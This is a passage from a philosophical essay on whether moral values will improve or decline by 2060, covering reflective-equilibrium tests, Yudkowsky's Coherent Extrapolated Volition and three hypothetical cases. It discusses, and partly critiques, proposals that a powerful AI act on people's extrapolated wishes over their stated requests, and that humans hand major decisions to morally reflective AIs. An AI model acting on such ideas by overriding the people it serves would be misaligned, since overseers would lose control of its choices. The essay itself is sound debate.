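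The trend is therefore weak evidence of moral learning. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that learning would have produced it, and a 60 per cent chance that wealth, conquest and imitation would have produced it without learning. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that learning occurred should then become only 57 per cent confident. Sauer, who believes in moral progress as firmly as Huemer does, argues in *Moral Teleology* that cultural evolution, unlike moral realism, can explain that progress.

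Huemer expects societies to converge over "centuries or millennia", so even a forecaster who accepts his view can't say much about the next generation. If the trend of 0.025 per generation in the random-walk model points towards the truth, each number still well short of the truth moves in the right direction about 69 per cent of the time over one generation and about 92 per cent over eight. The forecaster should lean towards expecting better values in 2060, which is a mild reason to favour delay. But she should drop that expectation for a country that imprisons its reformers.

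### What people would want if they knew more

People who doubt that there are moral truths can still judge values by what they would accept on reflection, as Karnofsky does when he asks what he would think after learning and reflecting more. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests that antirealists can replace the realist's "correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

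Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies this idea to humanity as a whole. He was asking what goal to give a very powerful AI, and he didn't want its programmers to impose their own values on everyone for ever. He proposed that the AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. This can differ from what they ask for now. A driver trying to reach a hospital may ask for the road over a bridge because she doesn't know the bridge has collapsed. Extrapolating her volition means working out what she would ask for if she knew. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where different people's extrapolated wishes agree, or cohere, and to hold back where they conflict.

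Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) criticises the general idea of judging values by what people would accept on reflection. There are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different values. If there are no moral truths, nothing outside the person makes one of these ways the right one. The person can't simply defer to her ideal self, because she first has to choose which one.

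The churchgoing mother of 1900 might want to reflect through years of prayer and scripture, in the company of people she admires. The divorced woman of 2000 might prefer to read widely and talk to people who have lived differently. Either could reach different values by using the other's method. Moorhouse and MacAskill list other choices about how to reflect, such as how to resolve conflicts among one's values, how to weigh first intuitions against a simple theory, and how far one is willing to move from one's starting point. They also doubt that most people would defer to the values they would reach on reflection. For example, a man buying his partner a birthday present may suspect that countless years of ethical reflection would convince him that his partner deserves no special concern, and still not care about that conclusion.

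### Asking both generations

A forecaster who judges later values by what she herself would value on reflection has a better standard than her current values, but it is still her own. A stricter test counts later values as worse only if both generations, each better informed and with time to think, would rank them lower, and as better only if both would rank them higher. Each generation may reflect in its own way, provided that it hears the truth and that nobody punishes it for changing its mind. This partly answers Carlsmith's objection, since nobody has to decide which method of reflection is right when the two generations' methods lead to the same ranking.

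In the random-walk model, suppose that the earlier generation puts individual liberty at 0.8, the later one puts it at 0.2, and they agree on everything else. Each generation then reflects and arrives at an ideal, which may differ from what either values now, and prefers whichever set of values is closer to that ideal. Since the midpoint is 0.5, a generation will prefer the earlier values if its ideal is above 0.5 and the later values if its ideal is below 0.5.

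| Ideal of the earlier generation | Ideal of the later generation | Verdict on the later values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Worse, since both rank them lower |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Better, since both rank them higher |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | None, since each prefers its own |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | None, since each prefers the other's |

The generations don't have to reach the same ideal. In the first row their ideals are 0.3 apart, but both are above the midpoint. Disagreements about anything else don't matter either. If one generation's ideal puts animals at 0.9 and the other's puts them at 0, each generation lowers its scores for both sets of values equally, because the two sets treat animals alike.

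When the reflections diverge, the earlier generation can still judge the later values worse by its own considered standards, but it can't claim that everyone would recognise the change as a loss. Divergence doesn't make the two sets of values equally good, and a moral realist would add that one generation may be right. If the reflections diverge on only some parts of a change, the test still gives a verdict on the rest.

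Agreement doesn't prove that the generations have found a moral truth. If the midpoint were 0 and each ideal were equally likely to fall on either side of it, two generations would agree half the time by chance. But if both would accept a verdict after reflection, the forecaster can present it to her grandchildren without first asking them to share her values.

She can't interview them, so she has to estimate what they would say. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that her own generation would, on reflection, rank the later values lower, and thinks that if it did, there would be an even chance of the later generation agreeing. She should then put the probability of decline at 40 per cent, rather than the 80 per cent she would give if she considered only her own generation.

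### Whether reflection converges

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would come to agree about what makes the future good and care enough to pursue it. People now agree on goods such as health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants will start to build very different lives. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move far apart as they do more.

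Moral truths might lead people to agree, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the truth to strike most people as strange. If moral beliefs motivate by themselves, people may prefer not to learn it, as some would rather not hear how much they should give to charity. Otherwise, people may learn the truth and ignore it. Without moral truths, there is little reason for different people to reach exactly the same values. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt the common view that human beings would agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs, because a force strong enough to make all humans agree would probably work on other minds too.

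The analogy of the walkers assumes that people choose their directions more or less at random. If good arguments instead lead people to the same place, those who reflect for longer will get closer together. The dispute is about whether good arguments do this, so the analogy can't settle it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's question also requires much closer agreement than the test for two generations does. They ask about mostly-great futures, which achieve at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach, and they think these are a narrow target. Two people might both decide that only pleasure matters and still build different futures because they disagree about which experiences are best. They could easily agree, though, that a society that tortures suspects has worse values than one that doesn't. Their views after reflection would therefore be close enough to compare the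 values of 2025 and 2060, even if they couldn't agree on the best use of a galaxy.

The two writers put more hope in bargaining. If one group cares about a familiar kind of good life and another wants as much happiness as possible, the first could have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies within reach. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be, and now estimates it at 5 to 10 per cent. Generations can't bargain as these groups could, since the earlier one may have died before the later one can speak. The earlier generation can only leave the later one some room to choose, or give the later one's values some weight while the choice is open.

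*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote while visiting Forethought, goes further. It argues that a world in which AI fixed something close to current values would probably miss almost all possible value. One reason is that plausible moral theories disagree enormously about what the best future is. Suppose the same resources could support 10,000 people with a welfare of 1 each or 10 people with a welfare of 10 each. On a theory that adds up welfare, the first world is worth 10,000 and the second 100. Another theory counts an extra life as good only if its welfare is above some level. If that level is 5, the first world is worth −40,000 and the second 50. A world designed around the wrong theory would therefore have almost none of the value it could have had by the standards of the right one.

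He guesses that a future that nobody steers by particular values would have less than a tenth of the value of a compromise among reasonable moral views, and that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. Together these guesses imply that the unsteered future would have less than 1 per cent of the value of the best one. He wants people to hand the most important decisions to AIs that revise their values by careful reflection, once there is strong evidence that the AIs are trustworthy and good at philosophy.

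If his guesses are right, a decline in values between now and 2060 matters much less than people think. Suppose today's values would achieve 1 per cent of the best possible future and those of 2060 would achieve 0.8 per cent. Raising the chance of reaching the best future by one percentage point would then be worth about five times as much as preventing the decline. A delay that improved people's ability to reflect could therefore be worth some decline, and rushing to preserve today's values would be a poor choice.

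The guesses depend on valuing ever larger numbers of happy beings. Someone who mainly wants people to live decent lives on Earth could think that locking in today's values, with the worst injustices removed, would achieve most of what matters. Bentham's Bulldog partly accommodates this view by suggesting that humans could keep the solar system while the AIs decide what happens to the rest. He also argues that values must either stay the same, which requires a terrifying lock-in, or drift until they seem alien, so drift can't be a special objection to letting AIs decide. But cases A and B both involve drift, and someone can accept A and resist B.

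It is also unclear how people could recognise an AI that reflects well. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying philosophers on whether they consider the AI better at philosophy than the best humans. But they would judge it by the standards of their own time, as philosophers in 1900 would have done, and might mark it down for the discoveries that make it valuable. He also suggests waiting until AIs from several companies agree. That would make it harder for one company to promote its own interests, but AIs trained on much the same human writing could share the same mistakes.

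### The three cases

In case A, the earlier generation gave an animal's suffering a weight of 0.1, and its ideal was 0.4. If the later generation gives it 0.6, the earlier generation would, on reflection, prefer the later values to its own, because 0.4 is closer to 0.6 than to 0.1. If the later generation gives it 0.8, the earlier generation would prefer its own values, because 0.4 is closer to 0.1. The later generation has listened to the farmers' objections for thirty years and would probably keep its view in either case. So case A is fairly clearly not a decline, but whether it is progress depends on how far the country went.

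We have unusually good evidence here of what the earlier generation would think, because many of its members lived through the whole period. Someone who was 25 at the start is 55 at the end and has had thirty years to hear the arguments. Huemer's trend adds little, because his liberalism concerns the equality and dignity of persons, not how much a hen matters.

In case B, the later generation can only reflect properly if it learns what the censors hid, including the prisons and the arguments of the people they silenced. Many citizens would then probably agree with their grandparents that a government shouldn't punish people for speaking, so on that point the change would probably count as decline. But thirty years of schooling may have left some people unable to take the new information seriously. We could ask what they would have thought if they had never attended those schools, but then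 somebody would have to choose their schooling for them, and the choice might determine the answer. This is Carlsmith's problem again, and the test can't avoid it here. The test also gives no firm answer on how much order and loyalty matter compared with personal liberty, since the earlier generation might give order more weight after learning more about countries that had lost it.

Case C is the hardest, because the two generations might need information that nobody has. If there is a God who wants people to put family and faith first, sufficiently well-informed people in both generations would know it, and both would probably rank the later values higher. If there is no God, many devout people would lose one of their main reasons for their outlook, though they might still value duty to family for its own sake. A forecaster can't tell which would happen without taking a side on religion,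 so she can't offer a verdict that both her secular and devout neighbours could accept.

Devout and secular people might still agree on narrower questions. After hearing from daughters whose parents disowned them for losing their faith, both groups could think that parents shouldn't do this. If the new majority came to believe that parents ought to disown such daughters, that part of the change could be a decline even though the rest was still disputed.
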